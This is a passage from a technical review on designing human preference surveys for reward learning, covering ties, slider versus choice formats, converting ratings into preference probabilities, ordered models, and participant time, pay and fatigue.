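| Bradley–Terry with ties | 60.5 | 76.3 | 64.6 | 72.4 |

Annotators saw no difference in motion in 59% of the pairs, so a model that calls every pair a tie matches 59% of their judgements. Random numbers do equally well for this reason. Plain Bradley–Terry did barely better, since it often gave tied videos quite different rewards. Training on ties made the model much better at recognising them but slightly worse at picking the winner in the remaining pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same extension of Bradley–Terry to ties, also with a threshold of 5, for the same reason.

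Recognising ties matters because the system is trained to maximise reward, even when the reward reflects differences that people can't see. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding ties between videos that had both passed a quality check. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed (77.6% without ties and 78.3% with them), but a video generator trained on its rewards scored 0.33 for motion quality, compared with 0.17 without ties. They did not add ties between two failed videos, because one failure can be much worse than another.

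Other results suggest that the choice between keeping and discarding ties matters less. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two with 10,000 synthetic labels on maze and puzzle tasks and found small differences, with neither option consistently better. The ties in that test were exact, so it can't show what happens when people call a tie because they are tired.

If several people judge the same pair, organisers also need to distinguish a tie from a disagreement. Three people who all call a tie agree with each other, but one vote for each video and one for a tie shows only that the pair is hard to judge. *TasteRoute* (2026), which collects preferences between generated videos, gives each pair the answer that most annotators chose. It counts a tie as half a win for each video but drops a pair if no answer has the most votes.

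### A slider compared with a three-way choice

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of whether finer answers help. Participants compared two videos of a robot by moving a slider from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave them 21 possible answers. Each end meant a strong preference for one video, and 0 meant no preference. The alternative was to choose one video, the other or "About Equal".

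The study assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height, and that people move the slider in proportion to the difference in reward between two videos. Once the difference is large enough for a person to move the slider all the way to one end, any larger difference gets the same answer. Choosing the first video shows only that its reward is higher. Moving the slider halfway to the end (0.5) also shows that the difference is half of what this person would need to move it all the way, which rules out many more sets of weights. If people made no errors, the worst possible mistake after a series of slider answers could never be larger than after choices between the same pairs of videos.

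In simulations of a driving task with ten features, Wilde and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 random questions, the match was 0.64 for the three-way choice and 0.75 for the slider. Ten slider answers gave about as close a match as 20 choices. But the simulated answers fit the model of slider use exactly, apart from some random noise, so the simulations couldn't show whether real people's answers would fit it too.

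In the online human studies, participants trained a robot arm to serve a drink the way they liked, considering the drink, the speed, the height of the path, the orientation of a pan and whether the drink passed over it. They first took a two-question quiz on the interface and wrote down what they wanted for each factor, to help them answer consistently. They then answered sets of ten questions in random order and saw the path the robot had learned from each set. Ten further slider questions tested the learned rewards.

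In the first study, 18 people used both formats with random pairs. In the second, 14 people used both with pairs chosen for their information gain.

| Measure | Random pairs: three-way | Random pairs: slider | Informed pairs: three-way | Informed pairs: slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of new answers (log-likelihood, higher is better) | −51.2 | −36.2 | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| "Fits my preferences" (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
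| Ease (1–5) | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Expressiveness (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Slider answers predicted new answers significantly better, but participants found the three-way choice significantly easier. They did not like the robot's final behaviour significantly more with either format, and they did not find the slider more expressive, although it was meant to be.

The test questions also used a slider, which could have favoured rewards learned from slider answers. Wilde and colleagues checked this in the first study with a mixture of three slider answers and three choices, and the slider still did significantly better.

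However, the predictions were not very good in absolute terms. Giving all 21 slider positions the same probability on each of the ten test questions would score −30.4, assuming natural logarithms. The rewards learned from the slider scored close to this or slightly better, while those learned from choices scored much worse because their predictions were too confident. Wilde and colleagues suspected that their model of how people use the slider was inaccurate, since it needed a lot of noise to fit the answers. They also thought the task was too easy to show a difference in behaviour, because ten questions of either kind were enough to find a path that people liked.

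The rule against preselected answers applies to sliders too, so the form should show no marker until the participant clicks on the line.

### Scoring one clip at a time

A comparison can't show that both clips are terrible. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by asking people to score clips separately. Twenty people new to the tasks each spent 30 minutes marking clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. Seven of them taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to move and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip.

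In White and colleagues' study, participants gave 14.0 scores per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison involves two clips, so they watched more clips per minute when comparing (17.4). Agents trained on scores did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. With the cheetah, however, one participant's scores led to very poor behaviour. The advantage of scores was clearest when the analysis included only the three most successful participants, which is weak evidence. Participants found scoring less demanding and less frustrating, but liked the two methods equally.

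Video-generation studies seem to give conflicting results about scores. In Liu and colleagues' data, reward models trained on comparisons were more accurate than those trained on scores from 1 to 5, at every training set size. Annotators could often say which of two videos was better even after giving them the same score. Lian and colleagues found that people agreed more when they judged one video at a time. Five annotators gave the same answer 77% of the time with pass/fail and 55% with comparisons.

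Some of that gap comes from the number of possible answers. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures were 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two kinds of label also measured different things. Whether a person in a video has a third arm is a fairly objective question with two answers, while a score of 3 or 4 out of 5 depends on each annotator's standards. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier dataset with multi-level scores whose corrected agreement was below 0.1 in one trial. Pass/fail would suit a question such as "Did the car hit an obstacle?", but it can't distinguish good driving from excellent driving.

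In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested scores from 1 to 10, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and corrections. They simulated all the feedback in ten tasks, with 10,000 clips for most types. The scores and comparisons came from the ground-truth reward, while the demonstrations and corrections came from expert agents. Other types matched or beat comparisons in many tasks, so comparisons have no built-in advantage for learning a reward. Adding errors harmed rewards learned from both scores and comparisons. But the simulation lacked the main human weaknesses of both formats, because every simulated judge used the same ten-point scale without drifting during the session, and the program left out nearly tied pairs.

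### How people use a scale

Two participants with the same preferences can give different answers on a scale from 0 to 10. One uses mostly 0, 5 and 10, while the other stays between 3 and 7. Survey researchers call these habits extreme and midpoint responding. Unless the analysis corrects for how each person uses the scale, the second participant will seem to have weaker preferences. A forced choice avoids this problem because it doesn't record how strong a preference is.

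Labelling each step of a scale can reduce differences in how participants use it. Bewley and Lecue's scale gave a meaning to the ends and the midpoint, but each participant had to decide what separated a 7 from an 8. Television engineers use a seven-step comparison scale, set out in Recommendation BT.500 of the International Telecommunication Union, with the labels "much worse", "worse", "slightly worse", "the same", "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Survey researchers commonly recommend five to seven steps with a label on each.

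Only one small test has compared different numbers of rating categories using clips of agents, and it covered scores for single clips. One researcher on White and colleagues' team scored the cheetah three times with each number of categories from two to eight. Three to seven categories worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people can't attach a clear meaning to many categories and become inconsistent. With synthetic scores, more categories helped in one task and hurt in another, so the best number probably also depends on how the boundaries between categories fit the task.

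### When does a finer scale pay?

A graded scale is most useful when each pair gets only one answer, because a single forced choice doesn't show how large the difference between the clips is. If 32 people each make a forced choice about the same pair, the share who prefer the first clip indicates the size of the difference. With 75% in favour, the standard error of that share is about eight percentage points. Bewley and Lecue's survey, with 620 labels and no repeated pairs, was therefore well suited to a graded scale.

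Finer answers also help when some pairs of clips differ much more than others, as in a collection that ranges from a beginner's crashes to smooth landings. If most pairs are close, people will mainly use the middle of the scale, and letting them pick the better clip or declare a tie records nearly as much information with less effort.

A scale with many steps is useful only if people can use the steps consistently. Organisers can check this in a pilot by showing participants some pairs of videos twice. If the same person's two ratings typically differ by three points on a scale from 0 to 10, people can distinguish only about four levels, and a scale with five or seven labelled steps would be easier to use. If the pilot is inconclusive, the finer scale is safer, because organisers can later merge 0 to 4 into "left" and 6 to 10 into "right", but they can't recover degrees of preference they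 didn't record.

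## How does a rating become a preference probability?

Bewley and Lecue converted ratings to preference probabilities with a straight line. They chose a *noise floor* ε, the smallest probability that a label can give to either trajectory, and spaced the eleven possible ratings evenly between 1 − ε and ε. If $r$ is the rating and $y$ is the probability that the left trajectory is better, then

$$y = (1-\varepsilon) - (1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{r}{10}$$

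With ε = 0.1, this becomes $y = 0.9 - 0.08r$. A rating of 0, the strongest preference for the left clip, gives a probability of 0.9, and each additional point lowers it by 0.08. A rating of 5 gives 0.5 whatever the value of ε.

Next, $y$ is converted to a distance, $\Phi^{-1}(y)$, the number of standard deviations by which the left trajectory's score should exceed the right one's. The table shows these distances for the paper's noise floor and for a smaller one. Ratings from 6 to 10 give the same distances as ratings from 4 to 0, with a minus sign.

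| Rating | Probability, ε = 0.1 | Distance, ε = 0.1 | Probability, ε = 0.01 | Distance, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.990 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.892 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.794 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.696 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.598 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

Evenly spaced probabilities give unevenly spaced distances because the normal curve flattens towards its ends. With ε = 0.1, moving from a rating of 1 to 0 adds 0.37 to the distance, nearly twice as much as moving from 5 to 4. With ε = 0.01, it adds 1.09, more than four times as much. The noise floor therefore mostly determines how much more a 0 or a 10 counts than the rating next to it.

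If ε = 0, a rating of 0 gives a probability of 1. Because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite, a single rating at the end of the scale would leave the fit without a finite solution. Setting ε = 0.5 turns every rating into a probability of 0.5, which discards all the information in the answers.

### Fitting scores to three trajectories

Suppose participants compare trajectories A, B and C, with the first-named clip on the left. They rate A against B as 1, B against C as 3, and A against C as 1. With ε = 0.1, the distances are 0.92, 0.41 and 0.92.

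No set of scores can match all three. If A is 0.92 above B and B is 0.41 above C, then A should be 1.33 above C, but the direct comparison puts it only 0.92 above. Least squares looks for the scores that minimise

$$(\mu_A-\mu_B-0.92)^2+(\mu_B-\mu_C-0.41)^2+(\mu_A-\mu_C-0.92)^2$$

When every pair has one label, the solution is simple. Each trajectory's score is the sum of its distances from the others, divided by the number of trajectories:

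$$\mu_A=\frac{0.92+0.92}{3}=0.61 \qquad \mu_B=\frac{-0.92+0.41}{3}=-0.17 \qquad \mu_C=\frac{-0.41-0.92}{3}=-0.44$$

The fitted gaps are 0.78 between A and B, 0.27 between B and C, and 1.05 between A and C. Least squares divides the 0.41 contradiction equally among the three comparisons.

If the participant who compared A with C mixes up the ends of the scale and enters 9 instead of 1, the third distance becomes −0.92. The scores change to 0 for A, −0.17 for B and 0.17 for C, so C goes from worst to best. With more comparisons per trajectory, one mistake would change the scores less.

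With hundreds of trajectories, a computer solves the same problem with matrices. The matrix to be inverted in Bewley and Lecue's formula has no inverse, because the labels determine only the differences between scores. Software therefore sets the average score to zero, as in the example.

Rewards for individual steps are harder to fit than scores for trajectories. Bewley and Lecue first tried a second round of least squares, which gave extreme rewards to regions that only an unusually good or bad trajectory had visited, even if it stayed for only one step. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video game players from team results, treating each region as a player and each trajectory as a team. The rewards were plausible, but they had to rerun TrueSkill from scratch for every possible change to the regions, which took too long. They therefore settled on the weighted averages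 described earlier.

The noise floor ε also affects how detailed the reward becomes. Bewley and Lecue chose the number of regions by adding a penalty of 0.01 per region to the squared error in the distances, and found that the reward was sometimes quite sensitive to this penalty. A smaller ε makes the distances larger, and probably the errors too, so the same penalty would allow more regions. Anyone who changes ε should therefore adjust the penalty.

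### Why the Bradley–Terry scores were skewed

Bewley and Lecue obtained their skewed Bradley–Terry scores with two fitting methods, an iterative one called minorisation–maximisation and a faster one based on a random walk. Both methods normally return the exponentials of the scores, called *strengths*.

A chain of six trajectories shows how large the effect is. Suppose each trajectory beats the one below it with probability 0.9.

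| Position in the chain | Thurstone score | Bradley–Terry score | Bradley–Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 81 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 729 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 6,561 |
| 6 (best) | 6.4 | 11.0 | 59,049 |

The scores are evenly spaced under both models, but the best trajectory has 89% of the total strength. When a program averages strengths to find the reward for a region, the few best trajectories hide all the differences among the rest. Taking logarithms of the strengths would have solved this without changing the model.

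The exponential can't explain the other problem, that a single wrong label often reordered the ranking dramatically, because exponentials preserve order. The choice of model also makes little difference in the three-trajectory example. Fitting the same labels with Bradley–Terry and cross-entropy gives gaps of 1.28 between A and B and 0.50 between B and C. The predicted preference probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C are then 0.78, 0.62 and 0.86, compared with 0.78, 0.61 and 0.85 for least squares. The participant's mistake produces the same wrong order (C, A, B) under both models.

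When only one comparison links two groups of trajectories, both models reproduce its label exactly, so a wrong label there does the same relative damage under either model. Bewley and Lecue did not report how often rankings changed under each method. Their observation is a good reason to test a fitting program by reversing a few labels, but it is not strong evidence for Thurstone's model over Bradley–Terry.

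### A 10% error rate is not a 10% floor

Bewley and Lecue chose ε = 0.1 to match the error rate assumed by Christiano and colleagues, but the two assumptions differ. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person responds uniformly at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so even when one clip is far better, the chance of a wrong choice is 5%:

$$P(i \succ j) = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(G_i-G_j)\right)} + 0.05$$

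A 10% floor would correspond to answering at random 20% of the time. To match Christiano and colleagues, the survey would have needed ε = 0.05, which gives $y = 0.95 - 0.09r$ and a distance of 1.64 for a rating of 0.

Bewley and Lecue accounted for human error by changing the labels. Christiano and colleagues left the labels at 0 or 1 and instead changed the reward model's prediction, because they thought that people make some mistakes no matter how much two clips differ.

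Whether the floor is in the label or the prediction matters when a participant picks the wrong clip by accident. Suppose the reward model scores the left trajectory 10 higher than the right, and the participant gives the strongest possible preference for the right. Under plain Bradley–Terry with a label of 0, the cross-entropy loss is 10. Changing the label to 0.1 lowers the loss to 9, whereas keeping the label at 0 and using Christiano and colleagues' formula lowers it to 3. The floor in the prediction therefore limits how much one mistake can affect the fit. Changing the label mainly stops correct answers from pushing the scores apart indefinitely.

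Bewley and Lecue's synthetic labels used the same limits. A program gave the trajectory with the higher return a probability of 0.9, however small the difference, and used 0.5 only for exact ties. Human participants could give 0.58 for a slight preference, so the human and synthetic experiments differed in the strength of the labels as well as in their source.

### Is a rating a probability?

Survey participants rated how strongly they preferred one clip to the other. The linear mapping converts this rating into the probability that the clip is better, which may not be what they meant. A rating of 2 could mean that the left clip is much better, that the participant is fairly sure it is better, or that most people would choose it.

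These meanings can lead to very different ratings. Suppose two cars drive almost identically, but one brushes a kerb. Nearly everyone would prefer the other car, so the preference probability might be 0.98. But because the difference is small, a participant might reasonably answer 4, which the line converts to 0.58. Conversely, a participant who cares deeply about safety might give a cautious car the strongest possible rating even though only 60% of people would choose it.

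Thurstone's full model can account for the brushed kerb example. Two nearly identical trajectories have highly correlated qualities, so the square root in the formula is small, and even a small difference in quality makes the preference nearly certain. For example, if the difference is 0.2 and the square root is 0.1, the probability is 0.98. Case V, which Bewley and Lecue used to fit the scores, excludes this effect because it sets the square root to 1 for every pair.

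Wilde and colleagues treated slider positions as strengths of preference proportional to the difference in reward. That view requires no probability or inverse normal function, and a rating of 0 should count exactly five times as much as a rating of 4. In the survey it counted 6.3 times as much, and with ε = 0.01 it would have counted 9.4 times. For ratings from 1 to 9, the survey's distances stay within about 13% of proportional ones. A high noise floor has the advantage of making the result depend less on whether ratings express strength or probability.

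Ratings at the ends of the scale are still a problem because least squares treats them as exact differences, whereas Wilde and colleagues' model treats them as minimum differences. If other comparisons suggest that two trajectories are 3 apart, a rating of 0 pulls the least-squares estimate back towards 1.28, even though the participant may have agreed that the gap was huge.

Ratings are also imprecise. For their studies with people, Wilde and colleagues assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a slider from −1 to 1. An error of that size equals 1.75 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and changes the survey's preference probability by 0.14.

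Bewley and Lecue's own check gives only limited support for the straight-line conversion from rating to probability. In Pendulum, participants' ratings generally agreed with the hidden reward, and the agreement was slightly clearer for ratings closer to the ends of the scale. This shows that stronger ratings carry some extra information, but not that a rating of 2 corresponds to a probability of 74%.

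### Asking for a share of people

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out a condition under which ratings of language model responses can serve as probabilities. They assume that if many people rated the same pair of responses, the average label would equal the share of the population that prefers the first. Individual ratings can be far off as long as the errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was one pound below the true weight of 1,198 pounds.

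When the condition holds, graded answers reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the left clip. If they must choose one clip, labels of 1 for left and 0 for right average 0.8, with a variance of 0.16. If they can also call a tie, labelled 0.5, and 60% choose the left clip while 40% call a tie, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06, so each label is typically closer to the true share.

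Liu and colleagues suggest making the condition more realistic by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This would give each rating a definite probability, but participants would have to predict other people's views, which they may do badly for an unfamiliar robot. In a preference survey they usually report their own view, unlike the people who guessed the weight of the ox, who were all estimating the same quantity. Liu and colleagues did not test the wording on people.

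The straight line breaks the condition. For example, if everyone prefers the left clip, the true share is 100%, but the highest possible label is 90%.

### Training on soft labels

Many researchers skip the distances and fit a reward model to the labels by minimising cross-entropy. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) describes the same loss that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. *SENIOR* stores only the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0.5 for pairs that a person can't compare. The loss also works with *soft labels*, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

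If $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the left trajectory is better, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is

$$p-y$$

so training increases the difference when $p$ is below $y$ and reduces it when $p$ is above. Suppose a participant gives a rating of 4, so that $y = 0.58$, but the model predicts 0.9. The slope is 0.32, and training moves the two returns closer together. If the organisers had stored the answer as a definite choice of the left clip, the slope would be −0.1, and training would push the returns further apart although the participant saw little difference.

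The loss for a soft label is lowest when the prediction equals the label, $p = y$, but this minimum is above zero. It is 0.33 for a label of 0.9 and 0.68 for a label of 0.58. Changing ε changes the labels and therefore the minimum loss, so organisers can't choose ε by looking for the value that gives the lowest loss.

Cross-entropy is much less sensitive to the noise floor than least squares. Suppose two people judge the same pair, and one answers 0 while the other answers 5. Fitting with cross-entropy gives the average of the two probabilities, while least squares averages the two distances and so gives more weight to the extreme answer.

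| Noise floor | Fitted probability, cross-entropy | Fitted probability, least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.739 |
| 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.878 |
| 0 | 0.750 | no finite fit |

With cross-entropy, a minimum probability of zero is a problem only if nothing contradicts an extreme answer. The difference in returns that minimises the loss is then infinite, so the program has to limit it in some other way, for example by penalising large rewards.

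Fitting soft labels accurately does not guarantee good behaviour. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI rater supplied the soft labels. In one task, the models wrote plans for everyday activities, and an AI judge compared these with GPT-4's plans. Models trained on binary labels won 66% of the time. Models trained on soft labels with cross-entropy were the best on average at predicting preferences, but won 36% of the time.

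The suggested explanation is that the cross-entropy version fitted the data faithfully, including the mediocre plans common in it, whereas a model that outputs its most likely answer does well only if the best plan stands out. A different loss, which multiplies the difference between the two options by $2y-1$, won 72% of the time. With this loss, a label of 0.5 has no effect, and a label of 0.9 has most of the effect of a definite choice. The three methods were much closer at summarising Reddit posts, where they won 17%, 17% and 19% of the time against another model's summaries. Survey labels are used to train a separate reward model, so these results may not carry over, but they are a reason to judge a conversion by the agent it produces and not only by its predictions.

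### Alternatives to a straight line

The simplest alternative is to keep only the direction, storing ratings below 5 as 1 and ratings above 5 as 0. This avoids having to interpret the difference between a 2 and a 3, but a slight preference then counts as much as a strong one. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of the language model Llama 3 collected four degrees of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded the rest.

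An *ordered model* keeps the degrees but doesn't assume that they are evenly spaced. It divides the possible differences in return into intervals, one for each answer, and estimates the boundaries, or *cut-points*, together with the rewards. If $s$ is the difference in return and $\zeta_k$ is the cut-point above answer $k$, the probability of answer $k$ or any lower one is

$$P(\text{answer} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\zeta_k-s)\right)}$$

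A scale with five answers might run from "right much better" to "left much better", with cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. When the left trajectory's return is 1 higher, the model predicts "left much better" 27% of the time, "left better" 35%, a tie 20%, "right better" 13% and "right much better" 5%. If participants rarely use the ends of the scale, fitting the model can move the outer cut-points further out instead of making all the estimated preferences weak. A scale from 0 to 10 needs ten cut-points, or five if the model treats left and right symmetrically, and 620 labels are probably enough to estimate them.

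Other methods leave the labels binary and change the loss. One subtracts a *margin* from the difference in returns before calculating the loss, for example 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". If the difference is 2, a "much better" label then gives a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.13, so training pushes the returns further apart. Another method, *scaling*, multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, as if the strongest answers appeared three times in the data. Suppose one person finds the left clip much better and two find the right one slightly better. Scaling raises the fitted probability that the left clip is better from one third to 0.6, because the weights are now 3 against 2.

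### Comparing the alternatives

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared margins and scaling on 7,118 pairs of language-model responses that people had rated from "slightly better" to "much better". On RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model gives the better response a higher score, plain Bradley–Terry and the margin version both scored 91.5%, while scaling reached 92.7%. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness, plain Bradley–Terry scored 92.7%, the margin version 93.0% and scaling 93.7%. The gains from scaling are small, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted it because of them.

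The strength ratings in this study were more consistent than most surveys are likely to produce. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers. They then discarded the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and a further 22% whose average was close to zero. Agreement between the original ratings was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. In a survey with one answer per pair, scaling would triple the weight of careless extreme answers as well as sincere ones.

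The most recent comparison includes ordered models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two datasets of seven-level human ratings, starting from three language models. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The first two columns below are averages over the six combinations of dataset and language model. The last column counts how often each method came first in the 12 tests.

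| Method | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels with fixed values | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaling | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Ordered model, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordered model, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Cut-points with a penalty for each one on the wrong side | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered model was slightly better than the others overall, but another method did better in five of the 12 tests. Estimating separate cut-points for the two directions usually made the results worse. This suggests that symmetry is a sensible default for a survey, especially if the program swaps sides at random.

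Soft labels with fixed values, typically 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four degrees of preference, are the closest equivalent to Bewley and Lecue's straight line. They had the lowest average on both tests, but soft labels did well in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On responses unlike those in training, one reward model reached 77% accuracy with binary labels, 80% with three levels and 81% with five. Another reached 82%, 86% and 86% with the same three kinds of label.

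The difference probably comes from how the labels were made. Liu and colleagues generated theirs with an existing reward model, so the average label matched the true probability by design. Their binary labels were random draws from that probability, which makes them noisier than binary labels that keep only the direction of a graded answer. Afsharrad and colleagues used real human ratings and had to guess the probabilities. Soft labels seem to help when they are accurate, but choosing a linear mapping from ratings to probabilities in advance doesn't ensure that they are.

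Ordered models also predict the degree of preference better. On 448 new pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut-points to reward models already trained with the other methods. These models predicted the exact level at most 16% of the time, hardly better than the 14% expected from guessing among seven levels. Fitting the cut-points and rewards together therefore appears worthwhile.

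The size of the errors is harder to interpret. When the ordered model ranked two responses wrongly, their rewards differed by only 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues took this to mean that its mistakes were less severe, but the two models may use different units, and a model that gives all responses similar rewards will make small errors by this measure even if it ranks them no more accurately. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

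If an ordered model can place every training answer in its correct interval, doubling all the rewards and cut-points always lowers the loss, so training never converges. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large cut-points, which has a similar effect to the noise floor. Nobody seems to have compared these methods on ratings of agent behaviour, where datasets are far smaller and many pairs have a single answer.

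### Measuring the probabilities

Organisers can also measure what their ratings mean by showing some pairs to more than one person. If one participant rates a set of pairs 2, and other people shown those pairs choose the left clip 65% of the time, the label for a 2 should be 0.65 rather than 0.74. The label then represents the share of people who choose the left clip, whatever the participant meant by a 2.

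Calibration needs a lot of data. Treating left and right alike leaves five ratings to calibrate, from 0 to 4. If the true share is around 75%, measuring each one with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 75 repeated answers per rating, or 375 in total. That is more than half of what Bewley and Lecue collected for each task. Sixty repeated pairs would give only about 12 per rating, with a standard error of 12 or 13 points.

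Sixty repeats are enough for a rough estimate of a single number, such as ε, if the organisers keep the straight line. They can choose the value that makes the line best predict the second person's choices. For example, if the second person contradicts ratings of 0 and 10 about 20% of the time, ε should be closer to 0.2 than to 0.1. The estimate is an average over all participants, some of whom are more reliable than others.

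If no pairs were repeated, the organisers can set aside a tenth of the answers, fit the rewards to the rest with several values of ε, and see which value best predicts the direction of the held-out answers. They should score only the direction because it doesn't depend on ε. If 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 predict equally well and lead to similar rankings, the choice hardly matters. All of this requires the original ratings, so the survey should save them as well as the converted probabilities.

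## How much work can each participant be asked to do?

Bewley and Lecue set their budget at about 600 labels per task, which they considered a reasonable demand on human labour. At their assumed pace of ten labels per minute, each task takes an hour of labelling. Split among 62 participants, that is one minute per task for each person, or four minutes for all 40 pairs.

This estimate covers only the rating itself. Participants also have to read the instructions, practise and answer questions about themselves. If each of $P$ participants spends $F$ seconds on these things, and the survey needs $N$ labels at $s$ seconds each, the total time in hours is

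$$H = \frac{PF + Ns}{3600}$$

The cost is $H$ times the hourly pay, plus any fee charged by the recruitment platform.

### Is six seconds per pair realistic?

Six seconds per comparison is probably too short for whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, but their clips lasted only one or two seconds. Participants in White and colleagues' study took about seven seconds per comparison with clips of the same length.

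Lyu and colleagues timed people comparing pairs of robot videos, each up to eight seconds long. Users of their plain page took 11.7 seconds per pair on average, not counting loading time. In the preliminary study, 12 people took an average of 15.4 minutes to compare 36 pairs, or about 26 seconds per pair, and the fastest took ten seconds per pair.

| Seconds per pair | Based on | 40 pairs (one participant) | 620 labels (one task) | 2,480 labels (whole survey) |
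|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Bewley and Lecue's assumption | 4 min | 1.0 h | 4.1 h |
| 11.7 | Lyu and colleagues, 115 pairs each | 8 min | 2.0 h | 8.1 h |
| 25.7 | Lyu and colleagues, 36 pairs each | 17 min | 4.4 h | 17.7 h |

People get faster with practice. Lyu and colleagues found that the time per pair fell during the session, so a slow start adds less to the average when someone judges 115 pairs. Participants in Bewley and Lecue's survey judged only ten pairs per task, so they had little chance to speed up. But some pairs are obvious at a glance, and participants can answer before the video ends if, for example, a spacecraft is already lying on its side. Twelve seconds per pair seems a sensible first guess for whole episodes, but organisers should time a few people before they fix the length of the survey or the pay.

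### What does a label cost?

Short clips make labels cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than one cent per label. The contractors' actual pay may have differed. The computer for a day of Atari training cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would gain little, because labelling already cost about as little as computing.

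Labels for longer clips cost more. At 12 seconds per label, pay of $12 an hour and a platform fee of 25%, each label costs five cents, and 5,000 would cost $250.

Recruitment platforms set minimum hourly rates. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, requires at least £6 or $8 and recommends £9 or $12. Haycraft Mee (2022) announced this minimum in April 2022, when it replaced a rate of £5 or $6.50 that had not changed since 2014. Connect, a competing service, has a minimum of $7.50. CloudResearch's *How many participants are you recruiting?* recommends $10 for quick answers, and more if the task takes extra effort. Universities and non-profit organisations also pay Connect a 25% fee. Prolific charges a fee too, and participants who fail a researcher's custom screening questions still receive a small payment.

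Researchers who underestimate the time per pair can break these rules, because Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants actually take, not from the researchers' estimate. If researchers expect 40 pairs to take four minutes and want to pay $12 an hour, they will offer 80 cents. If the median turns out to be eight minutes, the real rate is $6 an hour, which is below the minimum.

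Longer surveys may also need a higher hourly rate. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) that suggests paying at least about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for 30 minutes. The research also links the lowest rate people accept to their attention span and demographics, so a badly paid survey is likely to attract a narrower group of participants.

### When do people get tired?

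Comparing clips seems to bore people more than it strains them. Users of Lyu and colleagues' plain page rated their boredom much higher than their mental effort. In the preliminary study, many participants kept asking how many pairs were left, although there were only 36. The later version had a progress bar with ten stages and no count of pairs, because Lyu and colleagues thought a large number might overwhelm people.

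Kharyal and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. Their participants rated 159 single clips of Reacher, 115 of Hopper, or both, and the whole study took about an hour. The average workload was only 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This result comes from at most five people. Kharyal and colleagues introduced the questionnaire partway through the study, so the first three of the eight participants did not complete it. The published averages are consistent with seven completed forms, which suggests that some of those five filled it in once for each task. Participants never had to watch two clips at once, so comparing pairs is probably more demanding than the tasks they did.

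A questionnaire at the end can't show when the answers start to get worse. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study spent less time on each pair as the session went on, which could reflect practice or declining care. The study's consistency scores cover the whole session, so they can't show which explanation is right. Organisers who repeat some pairs throughout a survey could compare consistency in the first and second halves.

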